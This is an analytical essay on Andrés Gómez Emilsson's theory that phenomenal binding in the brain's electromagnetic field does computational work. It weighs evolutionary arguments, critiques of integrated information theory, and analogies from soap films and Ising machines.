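# Andrés Gómez Emilsson's argument that consciousness does computational work

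## What Gómez Emilsson claims and the ideas behind it

Andrés Gómez Emilsson is director of research at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a nonprofit that he and Michael Edward Johnson founded in 2018 to study consciousness, according to QRI's *Qualia Research Institute* page. He has a master's degree in psychology from Stanford, with an emphasis on computational models. Since 2014 he has developed most of his ideas publicly on the blog Qualia Computing.

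Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Whether they do anything is an old dispute. Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical processes produce experience and that experience has no effect on them in return. Thomas Huxley supplied the standard picture in 1874 with the steam whistle of a locomotive: the engine sounds it, and the sound does nothing to move the train. (A shadow is a cleaner case, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023), because a whistle does let off a little energy.)

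Gómez Emilsson thinks that epiphenomenalism "cannot be true". On Qualia Computing's *About* page, he argues that natural selection could not have made use of experience if experience had no effects. He thinks experience gives an animal a running simulation of the world around it, and that phenomenal binding, the joining of many pieces of information in one unified experience, makes this simulation powerful. Many philosophers would agree that experience has effects, but his claim that its unity does computational work is unusual.

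### The posts of 2015

In two short posts in the spring of 2015, Gómez Emilsson argued that consciousness does computational work. *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind*, published on Qualia Computing in March, argues against the idea that the mind is only information processing. In it, he agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that consciousness is much less unified than people believe. But he rejects Dennett's further claim that the unity is an illusion, because he thinks a purely computational theory would fail to predict even a small amount of unity. His favourite example is seeing one's own hand. A person sees it as a hand, with all the information about it already joined, rather than seeing a heap of shapes and colours and then working out what they are.

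Gómez Emilsson argues that a computer couldn't do the same because signals take time to travel. In a classical system, meaning one that makes no use of quantum effects, the parts influence one another by signals. If one part is removed, the others carry on as before until the effect reaches them, so he argues that nobody can define a state of the whole at any given instant. In an experience, by contrast, each part belongs to the whole at once. He adds that the whole also shapes the parts. When someone sees a cube, they see its faces as sides of a cube rather than mere squares, and he thinks that no account which builds strictly upwards from the parts can capture this.

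He makes a related criticism of integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness is information that a system holds as a whole but its parts do not hold separately. He says Tononi assumes that the mind is a classical computer and then asks which classical systems integrate information. In his view, this leaves out what needed explaining, the mechanism that unifies the information.

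In the March post, Gómez Emilsson also argues briefly that the unity of consciousness is useful. He says that binding partly fails, and thinking suffers with it, in simultagnosia (a disorder in which people cannot take in more than one object at a time), in schizophrenia and on high doses of ketamine. He also proposes a test in which surgeons replace the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, with artificial neurons that do the same large-scale job. If the patient's consciousness were then no longer unified, ordinary transmission of information could not be what had unified it.

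A month later, in *Why not computing qualia?*, Gómez Emilsson used a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to try to locate binding in the mind. Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the material that carries out the method. An abacus, for example, solves arithmetic problems, uses a procedure for moving beads along rods, and is made of wood or metal. Gómez Emilsson places binding at the level of the material. He argues that a person's experience of several things at once is a fact about what the mind runs on, and that a description of the mind's problems and methods will leave that fact out.

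This sets him against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Functionalists often imagine replacing a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. They argue that since every function survives, the mind should too. Gómez Emilsson doubts that the swap is possible. He compares it to replacing each component of a quantum computer with an ordinary chip that has similar non-quantum properties. At some point the computer would become useless, because quantum physics was doing part of the computing. If binding does part of the brain's computing, the silicon brain could crash as well. He predicts that something would visibly go wrong, whereas the usual worry in science fiction is that a silicon person would behave normally and feel nothing.

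Gómez Emilsson closes the post by imagining a conscious robot with separate representations of cats and of eating, each with its own sensory and symbolic content. To understand the sentence "the cat eats", the robot has to bind the two representations together. If its training leaves out binding, he says, it will have a "jumbled-up mind".

Gómez Emilsson distinguishes phenomenal binding from the linking of data, which software can do by putting "cat" and "eating" in the same database row. He explains the difference most clearly in a later essay, *The Reality of Wholes*. Functional binding, as he uses the term, covers any process that integrates information, including associative memory, brain circuits that fire in step, and the attention mechanism in a language model. Phenomenal binding is the fact that two qualia belong to the same moment of someone's experience. In another later essay,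 *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, he compares functional links to a pair of meshed gears, which turn together but remain two gears.

In 2017, the neuroscientist Randal Koene objected that the April post assumed what it needed to show. He suggested that neurons firing in particular phases of the brain's rhythms might achieve binding, and that other regions could then use the result. Gómez Emilsson replied in the comments on Qualia Computing that this would explain "functional unity", the integration of information to produce a suitable output, but not "ontological unity", the existence of one experience. He admitted that this makes ontological unity sound epiphenomenal, which he denies, so he predicted that chips that copy the inputs and outputs of neurons would work very well in some places, perhaps the hippocampus, and poorly where binding matters most. He suspected that those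 places were the corpus callosum and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with connections to most of the cortex.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have another reason not to equate binding with linked data. If two items counted as bound whenever one affected the other, or whenever a database associated them, binding would have no natural limit. Causal links extend from the brain to the body and from the body to everything nearby, so all of it would belong to a single experience.

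### From binding to boundaries

Gómez Emilsson does not think that qualia are a product of evolution. In June 2015 a reader, Bill Vanyo, asked why he thought they were, and he answered on Qualia Computing that simple qualia already existed and evolution recruited them, just as living things put electrons to use. He compares a mind to a complicated chemical reaction, which might never have happened without evolution but which needs atoms, and the possibility of bonds between them, to exist beforehand. Phenomenal binding corresponds to the chemical bond in this analogy.

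Gómez Emilsson's argument rests on panpsychism, the view that experience, in some simple form, is a basic feature of the physical world. In 2015, he said the version he had explored most was a strong one, in which everything consists of qualia and the equations of physics describe how qualia behave. In Qualia Computing's *Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields* (2022), he starts from the assumption that the universe is one gigantic "field of consciousness". This means he doesn't have to explain how matter without experience could give rise to experience.

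Attributing experience to a field also changes what has to be explained. If the world is made of particles that each have a speck of experience, the binding problem in its usual form is to explain why the specks in a brain add up to a mind instead of remaining what Gómez Emilsson calls "mind dust". But a field is continuous and extends through all of space. If the field is what has experience, there were never any separate specks to join, and the problem is to explain why the universe isn't one enormous mind. In Qualia Computing's *7 Recent Videos*, he calls the binding problem insoluble as it is normally stated. He would replace it with the boundary problem, which is to explain why a unified experience stops where it does.

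Gómez-Emilsson and Percy credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed treatment of the problem, in 1998. They also found that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had asked in 1951 why self-consciousness appears at the level of the body, when cells and political states seem to have none. They divide the problem into five questions. What makes the edge of experience sharp? Why does a person's perspective not sit at the level of a smaller system inside the brain? Why does it not sit at the level of a larger system, such as a choir singing in time? What keeps one person's experience out of another's? How does a series of separately bounded moments come to feel like one continuing life?

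In the 2022 post, Gómez Emilsson says an acceptable boundary must be objective, frame-invariant, causally significant and useful for computation. Frame-invariant means the same for every observer, whatever their motion or interpretation. According to special relativity, two events that happen at the same time for one observer can happen at different times for another who is moving relative to the first. So if neurons made up one mind by firing at exactly the same moment, that mind would exist for some observers and not for others. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy allow that approximate synchrony might avoid this problem, but it would require a cutoff for how approximate the synchrony can be, and an explanation of why experience should begin at that point.

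### From quantum coherence to the electromagnetic field

In 2015 Gómez Emilsson's candidate for the binding mechanism was quantum coherence. Many particles can share one quantum state, so that physicists can no longer describe them one at a time, which seems to make them a single whole as a matter of physics. His view was close to that of the philosopher David Pearce, whose *Non-Materialist Physicalism* proposes to save the scientific picture of the world by revising two assumptions, one about the intrinsic nature of the physical and the other that neurons are approximately classical objects. In his comments on Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson concluded that an artificial conscious mind would need at least a special kind of quantum computer. He also tentatively suggested that bound consciousness resides in the thalamus, while the cortex behaves as a classical computer, somewhat like the artificial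 neural networks of the time.

He later came to think that "classical or quantum" was the wrong way to frame the question. In the summary of his videos, he says that people who talk about classical explanations usually have particles and forces in mind. But a field can behave as a whole without any quantum effects. By 2022 he had settled on the electromagnetic field as the most likely candidate. Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett had each already proposed electromagnetic theories of consciousness, and he agrees with them that the field solves the binding problem. However, this creates the boundary problem, because an electromagnetic field weakens with distance and never ends.

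Much of his case for preferring fields to quantum coherence concerns scale, as he explains in Qualia Computing's *The View From My Topological Pocket* (October 2023). On Pearce's theory, a coherent state spanning the brain might last a couple of femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. Pearce doesn't see this as a problem, because we need not be able to tell from an experience how long it lasts. Gómez Emilsson's intuition is that a moment of experience lasts a few dozen milliseconds, some ten trillion times longer. That would be long enough for the brain's 40-hertz rhythms to bring separate patches of cortex together and for waves to bounce around inside the combined region. Quantum coherence also tends to involve few particles over tiny distances, whereas changes in a field's structure can be enormous, as in solar flares, where magnetic field lines change how they connect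 and release huge amounts of energy.

QRI's *Binding Problem* page keeps almost the same anatomy as the earlier account. It still describes the brain as a hybrid, with a conscious part at the centre, probably in the thalamus, surrounded by more conventional unconscious machinery. But the physics of the conscious part has changed, and a closed-off region of the electromagnetic field now has the role that coherence had before.

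### What a topological pocket is

Gómez Emilsson's name for such a region is a topological pocket. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies the properties which survive stretching, bending and twisting but not cutting or gluing. His picture is the twisted balloon. Take a long balloon and twist it in the middle, and it becomes two chambers that meet at a pinch. An ant on one chamber can walk to any other point of that chamber, but it can get to the other chamber only through the pinch. Each chamber is a pocket. Stretching the balloon alters the size and shape of the chambers and leaves their number alone, and this is why the idea appeals to him. Relative motion distorts lengths and durations, but he argues that it cannot tear a field or glue it together, so every observer should find the same pockets. (He is not certain of this for every topological feature of the electromagnetic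 field. In the October 2023 post he mentions technical doubts, raised by Creon Levit, that he had yet to work through.)

In the electromagnetic field, the pinching would come from field lines, the curves that show which way the field points. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that where these lines close into loops, they can enclose a region that energy in the same frequency range cannot cross while the loops last. They equate each such pocket with one first-person perspective. They call this an axiom and don't try to derive it. The pocket is bounded in time as well as space. For illustration, they give it a width of several centimetres and a life of perhaps a few milliseconds, rather shorter than the figure Gómez Emilsson gave on his own a couple of months later.

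A brain might contain dozens or billions of pockets, nearly all of them brief and rudimentary. A person's stream of experience consists of the pockets that take in the output of immediate memory. It feels continuous because each of these pockets picks up traces of the one before. Gómez Emilsson also thinks that a pocket could compute by vibrating as a unit, and that any pockets in a digital chip would not affect what the chip computes.

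In 2022 Gómez Emilsson defined a pocket as a region that cannot grow any further while every point in it still "locally belongs to the same connected space". Kevin Arlin, a reader who knew some topology, wrote that he couldn't make sense of this and suspected it was ill-formed. "You are right," Gómez Emilsson answered. "We need much more precision." Arlin replied that he saw a bigger problem, because nobody had said what space the pockets are in. It might be ordinary spacetime or some abstract space of field configurations.

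*The Reality of Wholes* has a clearer wording, closer to the balloon comparison, in which every point in a pocket can reach every other along a continuous path that avoids pinch points and separations. In the same essay, Gómez Emilsson acknowledges that strong critiques of the electromagnetic version have emerged and that electromagnetic topology "might not be it". He still thinks some kind of topology makes a bounded whole.

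## The argument from natural selection

Gómez Emilsson's main reason for thinking that experience does something is evolutionary. He usually gives the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Human experience has a rich structure, and the structure tracks information that an animal can use. Injuries hurt, for example, and ripe fruit stands out from leaves.
2. Natural selection builds and preserves this kind of structure when it affects survival and reproduction.
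3. So experience affects what animals do.
4. Those effects depend on how the experience is structured, because it is the structure that fits the animal's needs.
5. The best candidate for the benefit is phenomenal binding.

Plenty of philosophers would accept the first four steps. The fifth is where he parts company with most of them.

He has become more careful about how much the argument proves. Qualia Computing's claim that epiphenomenalism "cannot be true" leaves no room for doubt. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say only that if consciousness had no direct effect on the systems that produce it, its presence in every human would be "an extraordinary coincidence". They add that extraordinary coincidences do happen. (They also mention that some theorists want consciousness to have effects because this might rescue the sensation of free will. That is a motive for wanting the conclusion, and no evidence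 for it.)

In the 2024 essay *Digital Sentience*, Gómez Emilsson grants that epiphenomenal experience is "logically coherent". But if experience had no effects, he argues, we would have no reason to expect its structure to match the job it seems to do. Since it does appear to match, Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simpler explanation) favours the view that the structure does that job. This version of the argument claims the least and is the hardest to dismiss. It also changes what needs explaining, from why we are conscious at all to why what we feel fits what we need.

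The same essay also argues from the fact that we can talk about our experience. If a person's pain played no part in causing the words "it hurts", the words would be true only by luck. However, this argument doesn't refute the epiphenomenalism that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy target. They set aside the extreme view that consciousness is undetectable, since nobody could then be discussing it, and argue against the weaker view behind Huxley's whistle, which people on the platform can hear and remark on.

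An epiphenomenalist can also say that one brain process causes both the pain and the words. In 2015 Bill Vanyo, the reader who had asked Gómez Emilsson about the origin of qualia, wondered whether philosophical zombies would puzzle over consciousness as he did. Philosophical zombies are imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but feel nothing. Another reader replied four years later that "by definition, they would."

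### Jackson's polar bear

William James made an early version of the evolutionary argument in "Are We Automata?" (1879), against Huxley's view that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. James thought that a large brain is unstable because it is sensitive to small differences, and is therefore liable to go wrong. Consciousness would be useful if it biased the brain towards the animal's interests. Gómez Emilsson and Percy suggest something similar for the brain's electromagnetic field. They say that when a complex system is close to a tipping point, a small influence from the field could determine what it does next. They think this fits how we seem to make a few focused decisions consciously while the brain handles nearly everything else unconsciously.

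In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James also argued that if feelings had no effects, there would be no reason why burns shouldn't feel delightful and breathing agonizing, since everyone would behave exactly as they do now.

Frank Jackson's reply to the general argument, in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), was that evolution also keeps by-products. Polar bears have thick, warm coats because warmth helps them survive in the Arctic. A thick coat is also heavy, and the weight slows the bear down. Selection preserved the weight anyway because it came with the warmth. In the same way, qualia could be a by-product of brain processes that are useful for other reasons. The weight of a coat does have effects, of course, so it isn't an epiphenomenon. But if selection can keep a harmful by-product, it can surely keep one that costs nothing. (Jackson later gave up epiphenomenalism, partly because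 he found it hard to see how people could know about qualia that had no effect on them.)

I take it that Jackson's reply defeats the simple version of step 2.

The argument from natural selection depends on the match between animals' feelings and their needs, because there is no obvious reason for this match if experience is only a by-product. The fact that evolved animals have experiences does not by itself show that experience has effects.

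The epiphenomenalist can explain part of that fit too. If brain processes produce experience according to regular laws, experience could closely mirror their structure even if natural selection shaped only the processes. This would explain why we experience roughly as many colours as our visual system can tell apart. But the epiphenomenalist has to treat it as luck that burns hurt, as in James's example, because a law that paired injury with pleasure would be just as regular as one that paired it with pain.

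The part of the argument that best withstands Jackson's objection concerns pleasure and pain, and it has no obvious connection with binding. In *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, Gómez Emilsson connects the two by speculating that an experience feels bad when the parts of a bounded whole have difficulty settling into a common state, and good when they settle easily. Badness would then be a physical condition with its own effects, and selection could wire the nerves so that a burn causes it. This would answer James's question, but Gómez Emilsson has no evidence for it yet.

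### Would an unfelt field do the same?

Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher who holds that mind is more basic than matter, draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. In IAI's *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*, he agrees that selection can favour only what has a function. But he argues that materialists describe everything in quantities such as mass, charge and spin, and hold that these quantities are enough to explain whatever happens. On that view, the felt quality of red has no function. An animal that had it would survive no better than one that didn't, so selection could not have favoured it. He concludes that consciousness must have been there from the beginning.

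Several readers objected that not everything evolves because it is useful. One noted that our ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C about 61 million years ago, and that the loss has persisted though it does us no good. This is close to Jackson's point, and it is a stronger objection to Kastrup than to Gómez Emilsson. Kastrup says that consciousness *cannot* have evolved, so showing that it could have evolved as a by-product is enough to refute him. The later versions of Gómez Emilsson's argument require only that this be less likely.

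Gómez Emilsson's and Kastrup's views are closer than they first appear. Both think that simple qualia are older than life, and Kastrup is arguing against materialists, whereas Gómez Emilsson isn't a materialist.

But Kastrup's point about quantities is also a problem for an electromagnetic theory. At every point in space, an electromagnetic field has a strength and a direction. Maxwell's equations determine how these change, and the field pushes on charged particles. The equations contain no term for what the field feels like. If nobody felt it, its strength and direction would be the same, and the neurons would fire at the same moments. Showing that the brain's field influences neurons would therefore leave open whether experience has any effect.

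Gómez Emilsson replies that the field is the experience. He follows Pearce's proposal that physicists' equations describe how a field behaves, and that experience is the field's intrinsic nature. On this view, asking whether the field would do the same without the experience is like asking whether the winds would have flattened the town without the hurricane.

A traditional objection to identities of this kind is that animals with very different nervous systems can feel pain, so pain can't be any one physical thing. *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* (2024) answers that the objection compares a coarse mental category with fine physical detail. Pains also differ, and if we describe them in as much detail as the nervous systems, we may not find the same pain in two different systems.

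The identity reply is consistent, but it gives no special support to fields, because someone who thinks that experience is the firing of neurons, or a computation, can make the same reply. If every field is felt, no animal ever had the field without the feeling, so natural selection could not have favored one over the other. It could only have favored brains that formed large, useful wholes over brains that did not. For a panpsychist, then, the evolutionary argument has to be about binding, and it depends entirely on step 5.

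### Other things that consciousness might be for

A functionalist can accept steps 1 to 4 without appealing to fields. If pain is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away, then pain has effects, and selection can favour it.

Like Gómez Emilsson, Dessalles and Zalla (1998) ask in *On the evolution of phenomenal consciousness* whether experience is an adaptation or a by-product, and argue that it is an adaptation. But they think its benefit is to label mental representations, whose felt properties let us tell them apart and judge their value. They also give binding a role, but they think neurons achieve it by firing in synchrony.

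In *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution* (2021), the biologist Thurston Lacalli also starts from neurons. He imagines a map of all the possible variants of the circuits that evoke particular experiences, with the circuits for each experience in a different region. Inherited variation moves an animal's circuits slightly from one generation to the next. Circuits near the edge of a region are the most likely to stray out of it and stop evoking the experience, so over time the surviving circuits cluster further inside and the experiences become more distinct. Ordinary selection on wiring could therefore produce well-separated, useful experiences. Lacalli leaves open what experience ultimately is, because his argument assumes only that it is useful.

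Lacalli also thinks the unity of consciousness is probably adaptive but secondary, something that evolution refined as it added new kinds of experience. He compares consciousness to a skeleton, whose bones each have their own shape and purpose but are useless unless they work together. If he is right, unity is useful, as Gómez Emilsson argues, but it is not the reason selection first recruited consciousness.

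Two engineers, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), offer a more thoroughly computational rival in *Consciousness, natural and artificial*. They begin with the fact that brains reuse the same regions for different tasks. The visual cortex, for example, is involved in both seeing something and picturing it. But perception can also trigger automatic reactions, such as fear or recoiling from pain, before any reasoning. An animal that planned ahead by imagining a predator might therefore flood its body with adrenaline, or injure itself by jumping away from a threat that isn't there.

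Their solution is a switch, controlled by reasoning, that turns off or dampens automatic reactions to imagined events. The reasoning system keeps a record of the switch's position, and therefore of whether what it perceives is real and happening now. Sritriratanarak and Garcia identify that record with awareness of the here and now. They explain differences in subjective experience separately, by how each individual's past changes their perception. Their account predicts a consistent difference in brain activity between seeing and remembering, and related differences during hallucinations and in periods of lucidity in dementia. Engineers could easily build the switch into a machine, but it would be useless in one without automatic reactions.

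This is a plausible explanation of why animals need to tell reality from imagination, and selection could favour such a switch. But it is unclear whether the switch is consciousness. People are conscious of what they imagine as well as what they see, and a record with two possible values has none of the rich structure described in step 1. Gómez Emilsson could fairly say that they have explained part of functional binding but not the unity of experience. But to argue from evolution that they have left out something useful, he would need independent evidence that unity of experience brings a benefit that functional binding does not.

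### When binding breaks down

His independent evidence comes from conditions such as simultagnosia, which Qualia Computing mentions. Pearce also cites integrative agnosia, in which people see the parts of an object but struggle to put them together, and akinetopsia, in which they cannot see motion. Both men use the resulting difficulties to gauge what binding normally does for us.

One of the best-studied cases is a man known as R.M., who had damage to the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of his brain. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman described him in *Science* in 1995. When they showed him two coloured letters, he often gave one letter the colour of the other. Healthy people make this mistake when they only glimpse the letters, but R.M. made it even when he could look for up to ten seconds. He also could not judge where things were, and the researchers concluded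 that the brain needs a map of space to combine features correctly.

R.M. certainly had a binding problem, but it is not clear that his experience had lost its unity. When he saw a blue X as red, he still experienced a colour and a shape together, although the pairing was wrong. In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) argue similarly that a person whose experience feels fragmented can notice that two things don't fit together only by experiencing both at once. R.M.'s errors are therefore good evidence of faulty information processing but weak evidence of disunity.

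A later experiment complicates the case further. Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher (1998) gave R.M. a version of the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name a colour when they see the name of a different colour. When he saw two words, one of them coloured, a conflicting word slowed him more if it was the coloured one, although he could not reliably report which word had the colour. So his brain had linked colour and word well enough to affect his behaviour. This could mean that conscious binding adds something else, such as the ability to report a combination or use it deliberately. But the same injury had damaged his sense of space, so nobody can say whether he lacked these abilities because he lacked the experience, or lacked both because the spatial information was missing.

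Other cases separate function from awareness more sharply. In a doctoral thesis at Reading University, Fletcher (2020) argues against philosophers who hold that all perception is conscious. He cites visual form agnosia and blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. These cases are also awkward for Gómez Emilsson, since they show that the brain can do some useful visual work without awareness.

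In *The Reality of Wholes*, he says the reverse separation occurs in certain altered states, where people lose the ability to recognise and categorise objects while their visual field stays unified. He uses this to show that functional and phenomenal binding are different, but it also weakens his appeal to the disorders. If recognition can fail while experience remains unified, then failing to recognise things doesn't show that unity is gone, and the impairment may come entirely from the loss of functional binding. He needs a case in which the brain still exchanges information normally, but unity disappears and performance gets worse. The clinical cases fall far short of this, though his proposed experiment on the corpus callosum aims at roughly such a case.

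### The case against integrated information theory

Gómez Emilsson also judges other theories by whether they allow experience to have effects, and he thinks integrated information theory may fail this test. The theory uses a measure called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much causal power a system loses when it is divided into parts. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ counts as conscious.

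In *Fixed Buckets*, he objects that having the highest value has no effect, because neurons fire according to their own rules wherever the peak is. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue more precisely that the probabilities governing how a group of neurons moves from one state to the next can stay the same while another group overtakes it and becomes the conscious one. If the first group's behavior hasn't changed, natural selection can't act on whether it is conscious.

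He illustrates this with two people absorbed in a game of Go. If their interaction raised the pair's Φ above that of either player, the pair would be conscious and the individual players would not, though the game would go on as before. He allows that the theory may have a way to rule this out. He also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's calculation that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, all idle, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious.

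The 2025 paper is fairer to the theory. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson explain that, according to the theory, a conscious system is what really exists, and its smaller parts stop existing as separate things for as long as it lasts. Since only what exists can cause anything, the conscious whole, rather than the neurons, causes a person's actions, so on this reading experience is not epiphenomenal.

The difficulty comes when the system changes. A small difference in which neurons are firing could move the peak to a part of the brain that does not border the first. Either the original self stays where it was and is no longer the largest consciousness in its brain, or it jumps to the new location without passing through the space between. Theorists could avoid this choice by treating conscious systems as useful descriptions or patterns, or by letting one self belong to several systems at once. But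 each of these changes leaves all the causal work to the smaller parts and makes the conscious self epiphenomenal. Theorists could also deny that a self lasts for more than a moment, which would not make it epiphenomenal. The charge of epiphenomenalism therefore applies to some repairs of the theory, but not to the theory as its supporters state it.

A similar objection applies to topological pockets. A classical electromagnetic field at one point affects another point only through the space between them, and Gómez Emilsson himself writes in *Fixed Buckets* that "Continuity isn’t holism." A critic could say that the pocket has no effects beyond those of the field at each point.

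Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with weak emergence, in which a whole constrains its parts even though its behaviour follows entirely from the parts and their interactions. Their example is a traffic jam, which consists only of drivers reacting to the cars around them but can prevent a driver from going faster than ten miles an hour. A pocket would likewise constrain the field inside it by stopping energy from crossing its boundary.

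This gives pockets an advantage over Φ, because closing off part of a field changes what the field does next, whereas a group of neurons can lose the highest Φ without behaving differently. But weak emergence is very common. Dense feedback among neurons also constrains what each neuron does, even without a field. A traffic jam delays thousands of drivers, but no one supposes that it has a single experience.

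## Soap films, resonance and the brain's electromagnetic field

Gómez Emilsson's first piece of evidence that wholes can do useful work is a soap film. On Qualia Computing, he suggests finding the least wire needed to connect three poles by making a small model of them between two parallel plates and dipping it in soapy water. A film forms between the model poles, and surface tension pulls it towards the smallest area it can reach. Since the plates are a fixed distance apart, the smallest area also gives the shortest route. He calls this holistic computing because the whole film settles into the answer without anyone working through the steps.

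If the pegs are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, wire along two of the sides would have a length of 2. The film instead forms three arms that meet in the middle. The arms pull equally hard, so they balance only when they meet at 120 degrees. Each arm is 1/√3 long, for a total of √3, or about 1.73. The film settles into this shape, which is 13 per cent shorter than the wire, without any calculation.

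With four pegs, the film can settle into a shape that isn't the shortest. If the pegs are at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1 by 1.2, the film has two junctions with a strip between them, and the strip can run parallel to either pair of sides. The film's total length is 1.2 + √3, or about 2.93, if the strip runs parallel to the long sides, and 1 + 1.2√3, or about 3.08, if it runs parallel to the short sides. Both films are stable, because all their angles are 120 degrees and any small shift makes them longer. To get from the longer film to the shorter one, the strip would have to shrink to a point, leaving an X with a length of about 3.12. The film would therefore have to lengthen first, and surface tension won't make it do that.

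For *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Scott Aaronson tested whether soap film between glass plates would form the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. With four or five pegs, it often did. With more, the film tended to stick in a local minimum, a shape that no small change can improve although a shorter network exists. Some of his films contained closed loops, which are never part of the shortest network.

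Gómez Emilsson never says that soap always finds the best answer, so this doesn't refute him. Animals mostly need good answers quickly, and natural selection can favour systems that rarely get stuck. Proteins, for example, fold by settling into low-energy shapes, and ours mostly fold reliably because unreliable ones are bad for survival. But he needs to show that a conscious whole settles better than unconscious neurons could.

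### Machines that settle into answers

An Ising machine applies the same idea to many more problems. It has many coupled elements, each in one of two states, written +1 and −1. For each pair, a number Jᵢⱼ sets whether the energy is lower when the two states match or when they differ. The total energy is E = −ΣJᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where the s's are the states and the sum runs over all pairs. The user chooses the J's so that the arrangement with the lowest energy is the answer, and lets the machine settle.

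Suppose three colleagues who all dislike one another have to share two meeting rooms. Setting every J to −1 makes the energy lower when a pair is apart. If all three are in one room, the energy is 3. If one sits alone, the energy is −1, the lowest possible, but the other two are still together. Physicists call this inability to satisfy every pair at once frustration.

Gómez Emilsson is most impressed by machines that use light. He cites a 2019 talk by Alireza Marandi on Ising machines built with nonlinear optics. In a common design, pulses of laser light circulate in a loop, and each pulse settles into one of two phases. In 2022, Gómez Emilsson expected researchers to find a niche where such machines "vastly outperform GPUs", the graphics chips that run most AI. He expected that people would then learn to translate other problems into a form the machines could use.

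So far, digital chips have competed well. Hayato Goto, Kosuke Tatsumura and Alexander Dixon simulated a network of oscillators on a single digital chip (*Combinatorial optimization by simulating adiabatic bifurcations in nonlinear Hamiltonian systems*, 2019). On a problem with 2,000 elements, they got good solutions about ten times faster than a laser-based Ising machine had. Kirill Kalinin and colleagues built a related machine from lights and analogue electronics (*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, 2025). They estimated that a mature version could be more than 100 times as energy-efficient as leading graphics chips. But their prototype was small, and they ran their larger benchmark problems on a "digital twin", a simulation of the machine on ordinary chips.

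Gómez Emilsson's example of untangling a wire was also a simulation, run on a digital computer. One way to untangle a wire is to turn it into a diagram and simplify the diagram move by move. Another is to make every part of the wire repel every other part, so that it spreads out. Chris Yu, Henrik Schumacher and Keenan Crane did this in *Repulsive Curves* (2021), using an energy that becomes infinite if the curve touches itself. Much of the method's speed came from better mathematics for choosing each step. Gómez Emilsson doesn't think the simulation was conscious. He uses it to illustrate a view of intelligence as the skill of finding a self-organising process that one can set up reliably and translating the problem into terms the process can work on.

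This view of intelligence is attractive, but it applies to neurons as well as to fields. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network of simple model neurons also settles into low-energy states, and the formula for its energy is almost the same as an Ising machine's. The brain could therefore compute by settling even if its electromagnetic field did nothing.

### Attention and choice

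In 2015 Gómez Emilsson made the stronger claim that some mental work requires binding. He wrote on Qualia Computing that we make decisions by comparing how pleasant each option would be, and that we reason by gathering representations within our attention. He described uniting information in one experience as a function that we "do not know how to conceivably implement without consciousness".

Engineers had already built part of this. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (1998), by Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur, describes a program that selects where to look in a picture. It measures how much each spot differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness and the orientation of edges, and combines the results into a single map of salience, or how much each spot stands out. The locations then compete for the program's attention, and the winner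 is briefly suppressed after it is selected so that attention can move on. The program uses ordinary arithmetic to combine several kinds of information into one choice.

Gómez Emilsson could answer that this is only functional binding and that humans do the same job through experience. That may be true, but then binding through experience is only one way to direct attention. A reader named Tim Tyler made a similar point in a 2017 comment on the post. He noted that an ordinary computer could eventually do anything a quantum computer can, by simulating it.

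By 2022 Gómez Emilsson was claiming that a field is more efficient than a digital machine, though he accepted that the machine could approximate what the field does. The notes to the podcast episode Qualia Research Institute's *Qualia Computing* likewise describe consciousness as a way to find solutions in parallel "at wave propagation speed".

### How a pocket could compute

Soap films and lasers show that physical systems can settle into useful states. Gómez Emilsson uses resonance to connect this with experience. He identifies a moment of experience with a topological pocket, a closed-off region of a field, and in Qualia Computing's *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* he says that such a pocket would trap energy. Trapped waves bounce back and forth and reinforce one another only at certain frequencies. On a guitar string of length L, the lowest frequency is v/(2L),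 where v is the speed of the wave along the string. For a drum or a balloon, the frequencies depend on the entire shape. Any vibrating patch therefore carries information about the whole, and he thinks evolution could use this to make a spread-out organism act as a unit.

The patch doesn't carry all the information, though. In 1992 the mathematicians Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert found two drums with different shapes and the same frequencies. Resonance also takes time. If the far edge of a pocket changes, a patch on the near side vibrates as before until a wave reaches it. In 2015 Gómez Emilsson gave this kind of delay as a reason an ordinary computer could not form a true whole. If resonance is enough for a field to act as a unit, the delay alone can't rule out a computer.

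The proposal also has a problem of scale. Gómez Emilsson wants pockets that last long enough for the brain's 40-hertz rhythms to bring them together. But electromagnetic waves travel so fast, even when slowed by brain tissue, that a pocket five centimetres wide would resonate at hundreds of millions of hertz. At 40 hertz, an electromagnetic wave in the brain would be hundreds of metres long.

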